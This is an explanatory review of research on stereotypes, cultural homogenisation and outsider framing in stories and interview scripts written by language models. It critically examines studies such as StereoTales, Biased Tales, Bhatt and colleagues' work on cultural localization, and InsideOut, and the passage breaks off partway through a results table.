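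The researchers found 1,580 distinct links and asked 247 people in Britain whether they reinforced harmful stereotypes. They counted a link as harmful if the median answer was "agree" or stronger. About 15 percent of all links were harmful. All 23 models produced some, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, and each also produced about 200 benign links. Every model gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts unusually often and gave manual workers little schooling. Nine models gave Jewish characters jobs in business, finance or law unusually often, and twelve made the character Jewish unusually often when the prompt specified such a job.

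A quarter of the harmful links (a fifth, according to the paper's appendix) appeared in at least half of the models. Ten companies made the models, so the overlap probably comes from similar training data or methods, which the researchers couldn't inspect.

Stronger models did no better. The median number of harmful links was 34 for small models, 30 for medium ones and 33 for large ones. Among the 21 models with a score on a public leaderboard where users vote for the better answer, higher-scoring ones tended to have slightly more harmful links (a correlation of 0.48). This may be because more capable models follow the prompt more fully. The prompt asks for a story that reveals many details about the character's background, and each extra detail gives the software another chance to detect a link. Few parents or novelists would ask for a story in those terms, so the counts are a poor guide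 to how often ordinary users encounter these stereotypes.

These results are good evidence that a model can reject a stereotype when a conventional test offers it as an answer and still produce it in a story. Claude Opus had scored 99.7 percent on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. When Le Jeune and colleagues had the models rate the links, the ratings broadly agreed with people's (a correlation of 0.62). But the models were too lenient about education, employment and income, where harmful links were especially common.

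Six of the seven authors work for Giskard AI, which sells AI testing and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need it. They have released the stories, ratings and code, so others can check the results.

### The language of the prompt

Le Jeune and colleagues also analysed each language separately, this time without the lift threshold. Typically, about half of a model's harmful links appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. Links between rural life and illiteracy, for example, appeared almost only in languages associated with developing countries. Others, such as the link between poor health and disability, appeared in all ten.

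The characters' origins vary with the language of the story, which explains part of the difference. Among characters whose origin the software could identify, 84 percent were South Asian in the Hindi stories and 80 percent were Latin American in the Portuguese ones. In the English stories, 37 percent were Latin American and 33 percent were North American.

The researchers listed in advance the minorities they expected to attract more harmful links in each language. They conclude that models amplify bias against locally vulnerable groups, but their detailed results are more mixed. Of the 26 comparisons with enough data, seven showed a clear increase, including those for Latin Americans in English, sub-Saharan Africans in French and Italian, and people from the Middle East in Dutch. Four showed a clear decrease, and 15 showed no clear difference. None of the European languages tested showed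 a clear increase for Muslims.

Models linked Christian characters to more harmful traits in the languages of mostly Christian populations than in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Most of those links concerned poor schooling and illiteracy, and none concerned faith. Le Jeune and colleagues think that in Spanish, for instance, models tend to write a "Christian" character as a working-class Latin American, so traits associated with class and origin appear to be linked to religion. Counting how often a group and a trait occur together can't separate the effect of religion from that of class or origin. Other traits that seem to follow from a character's religion may also follow from something else that the model added.

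### Bedtime stories

When a parent asks for a bedtime story and describes the child but not the hero, models tend to fit the hero to the child. *Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) collected 5,531 stories from GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral, using prompts that named the parent's role, the child's gender and, in most cases, a nationality, ethnicity or religion. When the parent was a Persian father, GPT-4o titled a story for his daughter "The Moon and the Little Star" and one for his son "The Brave Little Sparrow".

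Across the collection, heroes in stories for girls had 55 percent more traits related to appearance than heroes in stories for boys. Only about an eighth of all traits were physical, so this is a percentage of a small number. Most heroes had far more traits related to feelings and thinking. The words most typical of girls' heroes included "hair" and "gentle", and those most typical of boys' heroes included "adventurous" and "brave".

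Rooein and colleagues also found that stories for non-Western children put more weight on heritage, tradition and family. Their evidence is correlations between words and labels. "Heritage", for example, had a correlation of 0.38 with African-American heroes and 0.48 with Jewish heroes, who aren't clearly Western or non-Western. "Wise" was typical of heroes in stories for African families, and "friendly" of heroes in stories for European families.

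As a further test, they trained a program to guess the family's ethnicity from the story. It was right 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for always guessing the same group. The task was easy because the opening lines mentioned the family's background in 91 percent of the stories they checked by hand, and names like Kofi and Mei gave further clues. The program's accuracy is therefore not strong evidence of stereotyping, since a story could reveal its intended reader without containing a stereotype.

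*BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026), a follow-up in eight languages, cites a 2021 finding by Lucy and Bamman that GPT-3 linked female characters with domestic settings and passive roles. The newest and largest test of differences between girls and boys is *Once Upon a Bias*, by Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026). For each combination of 16 models, 35 countries and 12 narrators, from grandmothers to family doctors, they requested five stories for a daughter and five for a son. After discarding refusals and faulty output, they had 62,873 stories.

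The researchers counted words from two published dictionaries, one for agency (initiative and achievement) and one for communion (warmth and belonging). Stories for sons had 8.5 percent more agency words and 6.7 percent fewer communion words than matched stories for daughters. When the researchers pooled the models, these differences had the same direction for every country and narrator, but their size varied. The difference in agency words was about 16 percent for families from Iran and close to zero for families from the Philippines.

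Agency words rose only from 32.1 to 34.9 per thousand words, so a 150-word story for a son would have, on average, less than half an agency word more. The counts also cover every character, not only the hero.

When three reviewers compared 50 pairs of stories, they largely agreed about which story had more agency, but their judgments correlated only weakly with the word counts (0.25, not distinguishable from zero). For communion, the correlation was 0.67. The evidence that daughters get warmer stories is therefore stronger than the evidence that sons get bolder ones. The researchers caution that they have no evidence of harm to children and didn't test whether human authors show a smaller difference.

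### Palestinian and Israeli characters

Models can associate a nationality with a current war. In *Analysing LLM Persona Generation and Fairness Interpretation in Polarised Geopolitical Contexts*, Aizaz and Nguyen (2026) had five models fill in the blanks in a short description of a Palestinian or an Israeli whom the speaker had just met. The blanks always covered the person's home, job and looks, and some versions added age, gender and social class. The speaker was a journalist, a peacekeeper, a traveller, a local resident or a world leader. In half of the prompts, the speaker was witnessing the war in Gaza. Gemma 3, Qwen3, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 each completed 640 descriptions.

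The models made nearly all Israelis middle class, whether or not the prompt mentioned the war. They divided Palestinians between the lower and middle classes when the prompt didn't mention the war, but most models made them mainly lower class when it did. Israelis were often software engineers, designers or entrepreneurs. In the wartime prompts, Palestinians were more often scavengers and water carriers, but also doctors and nurses. Changing the speaker made little difference.

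The contrast was sharpest for children. Llama made every Palestinian child lower class and every Israeli child middle class. Street vendors and water carriers made up 42.5 percent of Gemini's Palestinian children, while the most common job for Israeli children across the models was "student". The template contributed to this by asking what each child worked as, but it asked this about both groups, and the models could have answered "student" for a Palestinian child too.

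### Stereotype or plain fact?

Aizaz and Nguyen acknowledge that the war has forced many Palestinian children to leave school and help their families survive, so part of what they measured may be accurate. The same difficulty affects every study of this kind, because groups differ. Hardly anyone would call it a stereotype that all 23 models in StereoTales made children students and retired people old, because those links are close to true by definition.

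Le Jeune and colleagues therefore asked their raters a second question, whether each pattern was frequent in real-world data. The answers cut across the judgments of harm, as these examples show:

| | Raters thought it frequent | Raters thought it not frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Low income → little schooling (23 models) | Jewish → business, finance or law (9 models) |
| Benign | Child → student (23 models) | Farm work → owning a home (22 models) |

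The raters thought that 26 of the 50 links they considered most harmful were frequent in the real world, so they evidently didn't think a link had to be false to do harm.

The raters' answers record beliefs, though, and those beliefs may themselves be stereotypes. Official statistics would be a better check, but comparing lifts alone can still mislead. In an invented example, 12 percent of workers in a country are farmers, compared with 4 percent worldwide, so the real lift is 3. If a model makes 60 percent of that country's characters farmers and 20 percent of characters overall, its lift is also 3, even though it makes farmers five times too common. Researchers therefore need to compare the shares themselves and look at how often a model departs from the typical case.

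The settings in Biased Tales allow a rough version of that comparison. Of 135 stories for families from Tajikistan, 134 had a mountain setting. Rooein and colleagues note that this matches the country's geography, which includes some of the world's highest mountains. The range of settings is still narrow, because many Tajiks live in the capital, Dushanbe, or in the cotton-growing lowlands, and a child there would almost never hear a story set in a place like home.

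Geography is an even weaker explanation for the deserts. When the prompt called the family "Middle-Eastern", 76 percent of the stories took place in a desert. The figure was 61 percent for Egyptian families, 41 percent for Iraqi ones and 16 percent for Iranian ones. A label for a whole region should give a result somewhere between those of its countries, but this one produced more desert than any of them. Similarly, 74 percent of stories for "White" families had a magical setting, compared with 36 percent for British families and 9 percent for German ones. In these cases the vaguer label produced the more uniform stories. (The table can't show whether the same is true of religion, because its figures for Hindu, Muslim and Christian families are identical to those for fathers, mothers and parents, apparently through a copying error.)

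Similarly, wartime conditions could justify Llama describing many Palestinian children as poor, but not all of them, especially when the prompt didn't mention the war. They also don't explain why Llama never described an Israeli child as poor.

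## Do stories written for different cultures tell different stories?

Deserts and mountains are settings, and a model can change the setting of a story without changing what happens in it. Here is an invented two-sentence story in an American and an Indian version:

- Emma found a ten-dollar bill on the floor of a bakery in Ohio. She gave it to the baker, who told the whole shop how honest she was.
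- Diya found a hundred-rupee note on the floor of a sweet shop in Pune. She gave it to the owner, who told the whole shop how honest she was.

*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) calls this templated localization. The writer puts cultural markers, such as names, foods and places, into a fixed plot. In holistic localization, the culture also shapes the plot, the setting and the values at stake. An Indian story about honesty would then differ from Emma's in more than names and currency. It might begin with a grandfather who promised a neighbour a field without signing anything, and centre on whether his sons must keep the promise now that the land is worth a fortune.

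A template story can be useful, for example to a teacher who wants to give pupils in two countries the same lesson. Holistic localization doesn't guarantee quality, since a plot can be as clichéd as a name.

### Masking the markers

To measure how much models rely on templates, Bhatt and colleagues asked five models for children's stories on 125 topics, with each prompt naming one of 193 nationalities (for example, "for an Indian kid"). Most of the topics, such as corruption and recognition, came from surveys and theories of how values differ between cultures, so there was good reason for the stories to vary by nationality. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 12B and two versions of Llama 3. Each model wrote five stories per prompt, for a total of 120,625.

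The researchers first scored how closely each word was associated with each nationality, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

score = log[P(word, nationality) / (P(word) × P(nationality))] / −log P(word, nationality)

A word scores zero if it is as common in the Indian stories as in the rest, and above zero if it is more common in the Indian stories. "Arjun" would score high for India, while "school" would score close to zero.

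Next they trained a classifier to guess the nationality from the text. Its F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.97 on GPT-4o mini's stories, compared with 0.005 for random guessing. They then masked more and more of the vocabulary, starting with the highest-scoring words for each nationality, until the classifier did no better than chance. They had to mask 11 percent of the vocabulary for GPT-4o mini and between 9 and 17 percent across the five models. When they masked random words instead, the classifier's score fell more slowly.

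Finally, they compared what was left. For each pair of stories on the same topic, they divided the number of four-word sequences found in both by the number of distinct sequences across the two. The table gives the average overlap, in percent, between stories for different nationalities.

| Model | Vocabulary masked | Original stories | Markers masked | Random words masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
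| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11 | 2.99 | 3.76 | 1.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 11 | 1.61 | 2.06 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 0.93 | 1.25 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 2.18 | 2.82 | 1.20 |

Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the models mostly insert markers into a shared template. Their evidence does not fully support this, because they trained the classifier on complete stories, in which a name or a city usually identifies the nationality. The classifier could therefore do well without learning anything about plots. A classifier trained on masked stories might have found other differences, since masked stories for the same nationality were still more alike than masked stories for different ones.

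The method itself also causes some of the rise in overlap. Markers are words that stories for other countries seldom contain, so they rarely produce a match. Replacing them all with the same symbol creates a match wherever the surrounding words are the same. Random masking is a poor control for this because it also removes ordinary words that the stories share, which breaks up existing matches.

Even with the markers masked, two of GPT-4o mini's stories for different countries shared only about one in fifty of their four-word sequences. The researchers found "there lived a young boy named", followed by a masked name, in stories for all 193 nationalities, and "became a role model" in stories for 192. Phrases like the first are also common in children's books by human authors. Two stories can also have the same plot without sharing a single phrase, so the measure could understate how similar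 the stories are as easily as overstate it.

Comparison with stories for the same country is a better guide. Two masked stories by GPT-4o mini on the same topic and for the same nationality had an overlap of 2.47 percent, so changing the nationality reduced the overlap by only about a sixth. Across the five models, the reduction ranged from 11 to 29 percent. This is good evidence that nationality had little effect on the wording around the markers, at least in children's stories by these models, which date from 2023 to 2025.

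Bhatt and colleagues didn't test human-written stories with the same procedure, so it is unknown how human authors would score. The nearest human comparison doesn't involve culture. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) took 44 prompts and the stories people had written in response from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, then gave the prompts to ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Judges read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative. When the first story was by a model and the choice was between another model's story and a person's, human judges chose the model's 91 percent of the time.

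That figure comes from only 28 sets of stories, but an automated comparison of about 53,000 sets gave a similar result. Stories by models matched a human story in only 9 to 17 percent of cases. When the first story was by a person, the other human story was the closer match only 31 percent of the time. People answering the same prompt therefore produce more varied narratives than models do, including models newer than those Bhatt and colleagues tested. This doesn't show that people's stories differ more across cultures than models' stories do.

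Bhatt and colleagues also compared the markers with SeeGULL, a dataset of national stereotypes that people from the countries concerned had rated for offensiveness. They report that the markers for 19 countries, mostly in Africa and West Asia, were offensive on average. The markers included "violent" for Syria and "beggar" for Bangladesh. But the averages include only markers that match a stereotype in the dataset, which was less than 2 percent of any country's markers, so a country's score can depend on one or two words. The figure of 19 also appears to be for GPT-4o mini alone. And because the markers are matched without their context, "violent" would count as offensive for Syria even if it described a storm.

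### The festival in the small town

Finding out whether the plots are alike takes some reading. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, had GPT-4o mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries and territories, 11,800 in total. The prompt asked only for "a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", or the equivalent for another country. (They added "potential" because the model otherwise tended to summarise existing novels.)

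In the typical American story, a woman returns to her small home town after stressful years in the city. She learns that the town is in decline, or that a developer wants to knock down its old buildings. She organises a community event that revives the town, and she decides to stay. Of the 50 American titles, 23 begin with "The Last Train".

The Norwegian heroine, often called Freya or Astrid, lives in or returns to a village by a fjord, where a forest spirit warns her that people and nature are out of balance. She too usually brings the community together. Twenty of the Norwegian stories are titled "The Whispering Pines". In one story for Ghana, the young people have forgotten the old dances because of their smartphones, until the protagonist organises a festival. Some Indian heroines leave their village to get an education, but many come back.

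Rettberg and Wigers call this narrative standardisation. The stories favour stability, in that the protagonist restores something old and society hardly changes. They contain almost no romance and little serious conflict. In one Palestinian story, soldiers force the villagers into a refugee camp. The villagers paint murals and hold vigils, protesters around the world support them, and a peace agreement lets them go home. The Israeli stories tend to have vaguer opponents, such as masked vandals or a developer who wants to build hotels in an olive grove.

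Rettberg and Wigers don't count how many of the 11,800 stories follow this pattern. They read the American, Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli stories closely and sampled many of the others, finding little new after the first ten from a country. They also tested only one small model with one prompt, and they ask whether the prompt caused the similarity. It may well have contributed, since giving only a nationality encourages a story about national heritage.

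Stories for different cultures can differ more when the request is more specific. In *Which India Survives Translation?*, Rathore (2026) asked Claude Sonnet and Gemini for stories from three Indian traditions: the Pabuji epic of Rajasthan, classical Tamil Sangam poetry and Bengali folk tales. He used software to compare the stories' meaning with that of authentic texts, on a scale where 1 means identical. Average scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.66 against a story's own tradition and from 0.41 to 0.56 against the other two.

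Rathore still sees partial homogenisation, because the models' average outputs for different traditions had similarity scores of 0.52 to 0.66 with each other. He gives no such scores for the authentic texts, so it is hard to say whether these are high. The sample was only 54 stories, and some of their similarity to the right tradition may come from names like Pabuji, which appeared in both the prompts and the sources.

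### Is the shared plot Western?

The plot could plausibly be American in origin. Rettberg and Wigers note that, apart from the missing romance, it closely resembles the films of Hallmark, an American television company. They cite a *New York Times* analysis of 424 of these films, in 40 percent of which the protagonist returns to the small town where she grew up. GPT-4o mini comes from an American company and probably learned mostly from English-language text, which may well have included summaries of such films.

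The best counterexample comes from Norway. In the country's best-known folktales, a boy called Askeladden leaves home, outwits his opponents, and wins a princess and half the kingdom. He does not return home to organise a festival. This is a good reason to doubt that the generated plot is Norwegian and, because Norway is a Western country, a reason not to call the plot simply Western.

The forms that scholars usually describe as Western don't fit especially well either. *Fabula* (2026), a paper about a writing assistant, contrasts the three-act structure and the hero's journey with *kishōtenketsu*, a four-part structure common in Chinese, Japanese and Korean storytelling. A hero's journey normally involves a serious ordeal that changes the hero, but Rettberg and Wigers found hardly any character development. The festival plot looks more like one commercial American genre than the Western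 tradition as a whole.

Models can also converge on other plots. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) describes an experiment in which popular Chinese models continued the openings of novels. The models repeatedly wrote a three-part story in which the hero sets out, defeats the enemy and triumphs. This plot isn't unique to China, but it also isn't about reviving a small town. Evidence that models write uniform stories therefore doesn't settle whether those stories are Western.

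We also can't predict much about a model's plots from its stated values. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), models' answers to survey questions were closer to American values than to Chinese ones, even when the model came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Answers from GPT-4o, a larger relative of the model that wrote the festival stories, were among the closest to American ones. Based on these answers, one might expect the models to write about people who leave home and make their own way.

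Cultures also have many lessons in common. An Arabic proverb says that a man who doesn't know what a falcon is will roast it, and an English one says that you never miss the water till the well runs dry. Both are about failing to value what you have. In *Same Lesson, Different Story*, Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues (2026) used 414 proverbs to get about 13,000 stories from four models in 15 languages. When they replaced a proverb with its counterpart in another language, the story's overall meaning changed only modestly, but in some cases different characters took the initiative or held power. The researchers selected examples that showed this shift, so the examples don't show how common it is. They do show that two stories aren't necessarily equivalent just because they teach the same lesson.

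### Stories from richer and poorer countries

Even if models mostly vary the markers, they may supply a richer set for some countries than for others. *Richer Output for Richer Countries* (Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2024) analysed about 200,000 stories set in cities, towns and villages in 190 countries, written by GPT-4, two Mistral models and two versions of Llama 3. Its measure of uniqueness gives a high score to words that are common in one place's stories and rare elsewhere, such as "dosa" in stories set in India.

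Uniqueness was only weakly correlated with national wealth, despite the paper's title. The correlation with GDP per person ranged from 0.08 to 0.28, depending on the model, so wealth accounted for at most 8 percent of the variation between countries. India consistently scored among the highest, along with Italy, Japan and the United States. Uniqueness was more strongly correlated, at 0.27 to 0.41, with how often a country appears in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. A poor country can therefore get more distinctive stories than a rich one if people write about it more.

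Place names correlated more strongly with wealth, at 0.35 to 0.49. Stories from North America mentioned about twice as many places as stories from sub-Saharan Africa. But both measures count words, so a story could score well on them and still have a borrowed plot.

The clearest difference was in mood. GPT-4 labelled 47 percent of the stories from sub-Saharan Africa as containing hardship, compared with 20 percent of those from North America. Hardship was negatively correlated with GDP per person (−0.38 to −0.54). Some of this difference reflects real differences in living conditions, and these figures can't show whether the models exaggerate them. But they do suggest that nationality changes more than names and food. About 99 percent of all the stories expressed some joy, consistent with the happy endings Rettberg and Wigers found.

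### Why the same story keeps coming back

Models repeat themselves even when the prompt doesn't mention a culture. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo model, using prompts like "Write a story." Of these stories, 88.3 percent contained at least one of the same 11 words. Three were names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven were occupations, such as keeper and clockmaker, and the last was "lighthouse", which appeared in 51 percent of the stories.

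To find the source, the researchers compared these stories with novels published between 2007 and 2021 and with OLMo 3's training data, which is public. The table shows how often three of the words occur per million words.

| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Web fiction (pretraining) | Stories in post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
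| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

With published literature ruled out, Hamilton and Mimno point to preference data, which are judgments about which answers are better, used in post-training. One of the 11 words appeared in 3.0 percent of the stories in the first stage of OLMo's post-training, where the model imitates examples, 8.0 percent in the preference stage, and 10.9 percent in the reinforcement learning that followed. But the first stage had so many more stories that it still contained most of those with these words, about 2,100 out of 3,000. The link to preference data therefore rests on the share of such stories, not their number. Frequency alone can't explain why they made up about 4 percent of the post-training stories but 88 percent of the output.

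Preference training can magnify a small advantage, however. In the standard theory, it changes the probability of each story like this:

P(after) ∝ P(before) × exp(score / β)

The score reflects how much the raters like the story, and β controls how far the model may move from its earlier behaviour. Suppose 4 percent of a model's stories are about lighthouses, these stories score one point higher than the others, and β is 0.3. Training then multiplies the odds of lighthouse stories by e^(1/0.3), or about 28, and their share rises from 4 to 54 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a mild preference could make one plot dominant.

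Raters may well prefer familiar text. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, cite research showing that people who compare answers tend to favour it. Hamilton and Mimno offer another explanation, which they present as speculation. Many of OLMo's post-training stories are fan fiction or contain adult material, so a model that learns to avoid copyrighted characters and sex may fall back on the safest stories it has seen. Rettberg and Wigers also suspect that filtering out violent content partly explains why the generated stories they studied are so mild.

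Thennal D K and Hatzel also provide some independent support, having tested a small OLMo 3 model after each stage of post-training. After the first stage, the model's own story was a closer match than someone else's 63 percent of the time, the lowest figure for any of their models but still twice the human figure of 31 percent. Much of the sameness was therefore present before preference training began.

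Hamilton and Mimno's findings about lighthouses do not directly explain the festivals in Rettberg and Wigers's stories. Hamilton and Mimno used only English prompts with no nationality, and they could inspect the training data of only one of their four models. Mozo Quesada and colleagues, who studied 20 models in four languages, found that the names a model overuses depend on both the model and the language. It is plausible that training favours gentle stories about small communities and that a nationality in the prompt then changes the names and settings, replacing Elias with Freya and the lighthouse with a fjord. Running Rettberg and Wigers's prompts on OLMo after each stage of its training would show when the festivals first appear.

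## From whose point of view is an interview script written?

A narrator can describe a Norwegian village as one of the villagers or as a visitor. In fiction it is often hard to tell which, since a narrator need not reveal whether she grew up with the festival she describes. An interviewer has to speak to a local person, though, and the questions usually show how much the two of them share. Here are two invented questions for a dancer, one in Chicago and one in Lusaka, the capital of Zambia:

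- "We all know what Thanksgiving dinner is like when somebody has news. How did you tell your family that you were going to dance for a living?"
- "Could you explain what dance means in your culture, and how your people keep its traditions alive today?"

The Chicago reporter speaks as an insider. She assumes that the dancer and the readers know Thanksgiving, and she asks about one person's life. The Lusaka reporter uses "your culture" and "your people", which place her outside the group, and she asks the dancer to speak for a whole culture. Both questions are polite, and either could start a good interview. The concern is that a writer may regularly use the first approach for Americans and the second for everyone else.

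### One reporter in ten countries

Wan, Chen and Chang (2025), in *Which Cultural Lens Do Models Adopt?*, tested which stance models take when the prompt doesn't specify the reporter's nationality. They presented a revised version, *InsideOut*, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. They prompted models to act as a journalist on location and write a complete interview about the local culture, including the answers, with someone such as Chipo, a 30-year-old dancer in Zambia. For each of ten countries, they combined four names, five ages, five occupations and four wordings of the request to make 400 prompts, or 4,000 in total.

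The five models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and DeepSeek's 7B chat model. They came out in 2023 and 2024, and all except GPT-4o are small. OpenAI's o4-mini then classified each script by whether the interviewer's language suggested someone from outside the interviewee's culture.

The countries were the United States, China, Russia, Zambia, Papua New Guinea, Mexico, India, the United Arab Emirates, Pakistan and Cuba. Wan and colleagues describe choosing two from each of five continents, but four of these are in Asia and only one is in Africa. More importantly, the list leaves out Britain, Australia and France. The experiment can compare the United States with nine other countries, but it can't show whether a model that writes as an insider about the United States would do the same for Britain or France.

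### How often the reporter sounded foreign

The basic measure is the share of a country's scripts in which the reporter sounds like an outsider, which Wan and colleagues call the Cultural Externality Percentage. For GPT-4o it was 6.50 percent in the United States. The percentages for the other nine countries, which ranged from 42.22 for China to 72.53 for Papua New Guinea, add up to 523.98, so their average was:

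523.98 / 9 = 58.22

The Cultural Alignment Gap is the difference between the two:

58.22 − 6.50 = 51.72

(The paper's formula subtracts in the opposite order and would give −51.72, but its tables print the gap as a positive number.)

A third measure, Cultural Perspective Deviation, is the standard deviation of the ten countries' percentages. It would be zero if the reporter sounded foreign equally often everywhere. The formula in the paper is:

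deviation = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / 10)

Here xᵢ is a country's percentage and x̄ is the average of all ten, which is 53.05 for GPT-4o. The squared differences add up to about 3,225, so the formula gives 17.96. The paper prints 18.93, the result of dividing by nine instead of ten, as statisticians do when they estimate a spread from a sample. This slip is harmless. More importantly, the United States alone contributes about two-thirds of the 3,225, so this measure mostly repeats what the gap already shows.

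The table gives the percentage of scripts with an outsider reporter for four of the countries, and the average for all nine countries other than the United States.

| Model | United States | India | China | Papua New Guinea | Average of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 50.9 | 42.2 | 72.5 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 39.5 | 48.9 | 94.0 | 54.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7 | 20.6 | 46.4 | 85.0 | 57.1 |
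| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2 | 18.9 | 44.8 | 86.6 | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 21.0 | 47.7 | 51.6 | 79.2 | 60.2 |

With up to 400 scripts per country, these differences are too large to be due to chance. Every model made the reporter an insider far more often in scripts about the United States than in scripts about the other countries on average. Even the two Chinese models did this more often for the United States than for China. All the prompts were in English, however, and prompts in Chinese might well have produced more reporters who were insiders in China.

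According to the 2026 abstract, models "disproportionately default" to outsider stances for non-Western cultures. This is true of Papua New Guinea, where the five models average 83 percent outsider stances. But the averages for India, China and Pakistan are 36, 47 and 48 percent, so most reporters in those countries sounded like insiders. Qwen's reporter sounded like an outsider slightly less often in India than DeepSeek's did in the United States. One untested explanation is that the models' training data includes many English-language interviews by Indian journalists and few by Papua New Guinean ones.

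The prompt's language could also justify part of the gap. An article in English about Russian culture probably has foreign readers, while one about American culture probably has American readers, so a sensible writer might explain more about Russian culture. But language can't be the whole explanation. English is an official language in Zambia and Papua New Guinea as well as in India and Pakistan, yet GPT-4o's reporter sounded foreign in 60 percent of the Zambian scripts.

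### Checking the judge

Whether a reporter sounds like an outsider is partly a matter of taste. Two college students familiar with cultural studies each labelled 100 of GPT-4o's scripts, ten per country. Wan and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the matches two people would get by guessing:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

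The students' kappa was 0.60. If each student had labelled half of the scripts as outsider scripts, chance agreement would be 0.5, and a kappa of 0.60 would mean that they agreed on 80 scripts and disagreed on 20.

When the researchers added o4-mini as a third annotator, a related statistic was 0.53. The next best of the seven models they tried, GPT-5 mini, scored 0.38, and Llama scored below zero. The 0.53 is probably a little too high, since the researchers chose o4-mini because it did best on these scripts. They also checked it only on scripts by GPT-4o, not on those by the other four models.

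Random mistakes by the judge would pull every country's percentage towards the middle, making the gap look smaller than it is. Mistakes could create a gap only if they depended on the country. They might, because o4-mini may favour the same American point of view as the models it judged. For example, it might pass "What does Thanksgiving mean to your family?" but mark the same question about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, as an outsider's. Researchers could test for this by swapping the countries, names and festivals in a set of scripts and running the judge again. Such a bias could change the size of the gap, but it would have to be very large to account for 50 points.

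### What the reporters asked about

According to Wan and colleagues, the American questions dwelt on personal growth and self-reflection, while the Chinese and Pakistani ones concerned traditions and how they affect people today. The researchers object that such questions treat tradition and modern life as opposites, as if every country had to overcome its customs to become modern. They also compared each country's scripts with all the others to find its most distinctive words. Some of these were:

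- United States: "inclusion", "individualism", "immigrants", "jazz", "systemic"
- China: "filial", "piety", "opera", "lantern", "dragon"
- Russia: "ballet", "soviet", "swan", "pancakes", "orthodox"
- Zambia: "maize", "initiation", "proverbs", "womanhood", "healers"
- Papua New Guinea: "feathers", "headdresses", "tribes", "mud", "ceremonial"

A Zambian reader would learn about rites and crops from these scripts, while an American reader would learn about ideas. Generated portraits show a similar contrast: the words "culture" and "heritage" were typical of portraits of several minorities but not of White people.

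But the lists probably exaggerate the difference. A word can be distinctive because other countries' scripts lack it, even if it is rare in its own, and no other country was likely to score highly on "lantern". The prompts asked about culture, and three of the five occupations were artist, dancer and writer, so ballet in a Russian interview is unsurprising. The American list also includes clichés, such as "jazz" and "melting" (presumably from "melting pot"). Counting how many of Chipo's questions were about her work and how many were about Zambia would be more informative.

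Wan and colleagues also ran a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together. They used only one topic per country, so the result is little more than a list of common words. "Think" was among the top five words only for the United States, while "traditional" was among them for most of the other countries. They interpret "think" as a sign of introspection, but it could equally come from people beginning their answers with "I think".

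### Is the cause ignorance?

Wan and colleagues tested whether a model sounds like a foreigner in Zambia because it has little information about the country. They collected texts about each culture from Wikipedia and the discussion site Reddit, and added the five most relevant to GPT-4o's prompts. This did not improve the results, so they turned to the idea that models lack an understanding of what fairness requires in an interview.

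The test rules out less than it seems to, because GPT-4o could have plenty of facts about Zambia and still lack examples of Zambians interviewing Zambians. An encyclopedia article explains a ceremony to people who have never attended one, so a reporter who has just read it may well sound more like a visitor. Reddit is more colloquial, but five retrieved passages are a poor substitute for the thousands of interviews, columns and arguments from which a model may have learned how Americans talk to one another. The researchers describe the experiment as preliminary and ran it on only one model.

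In their other test, they added fairness instructions to the prompt. To get these, they asked GPT-4o how to write interviews without sounding too familiar or too unfamiliar with a culture, and it produced ten guidelines with sample questions. Some are ordinary good practice, such as asking whether a custom is regional and whether people in the community disagree about it. Others are warnings against comparing a culture with American norms or asking what "challenges" it faces in becoming modern. All five models had a smaller gap when the prompt included these guidelines.

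Wan and colleagues take this improvement as support for their idea that the models lacked awareness of fairness. It shows that the models follow instructions about tone, but it is only weak evidence about why their tone was different before. The recommended questions also include "How would you explain this custom to someone unfamiliar with it?" and one about a practice that matters in "your community". These are questions an outsider would ask, so a model that copies them will sound like an outsider whether the interview is set in Ohio or Lusaka.

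### What happened when the gap narrowed

The researchers also built pipelines that rewrite a finished draft. In the simplest, one model writes a script, looks for fairness problems in it and revises it. In another, three copies of the model split the drafting, criticising and rewriting. The 2026 version added a pipeline in which the model decides after each round whether to revise the script again.

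To save computing time, the researchers tested the remedies on a random sample of 50 prompts per country. The table shows GPT-4o's outsider percentages and the gap in points as printed in the paper.

| GPT-4o | United States | China | India | Papua New Guinea | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.0 | 43.2 | 40.9 | 80.9 | 56.3 |
| Fairness instructions | 48.8 | 76.6 | 93.2 | 100.0 | 36.9 |
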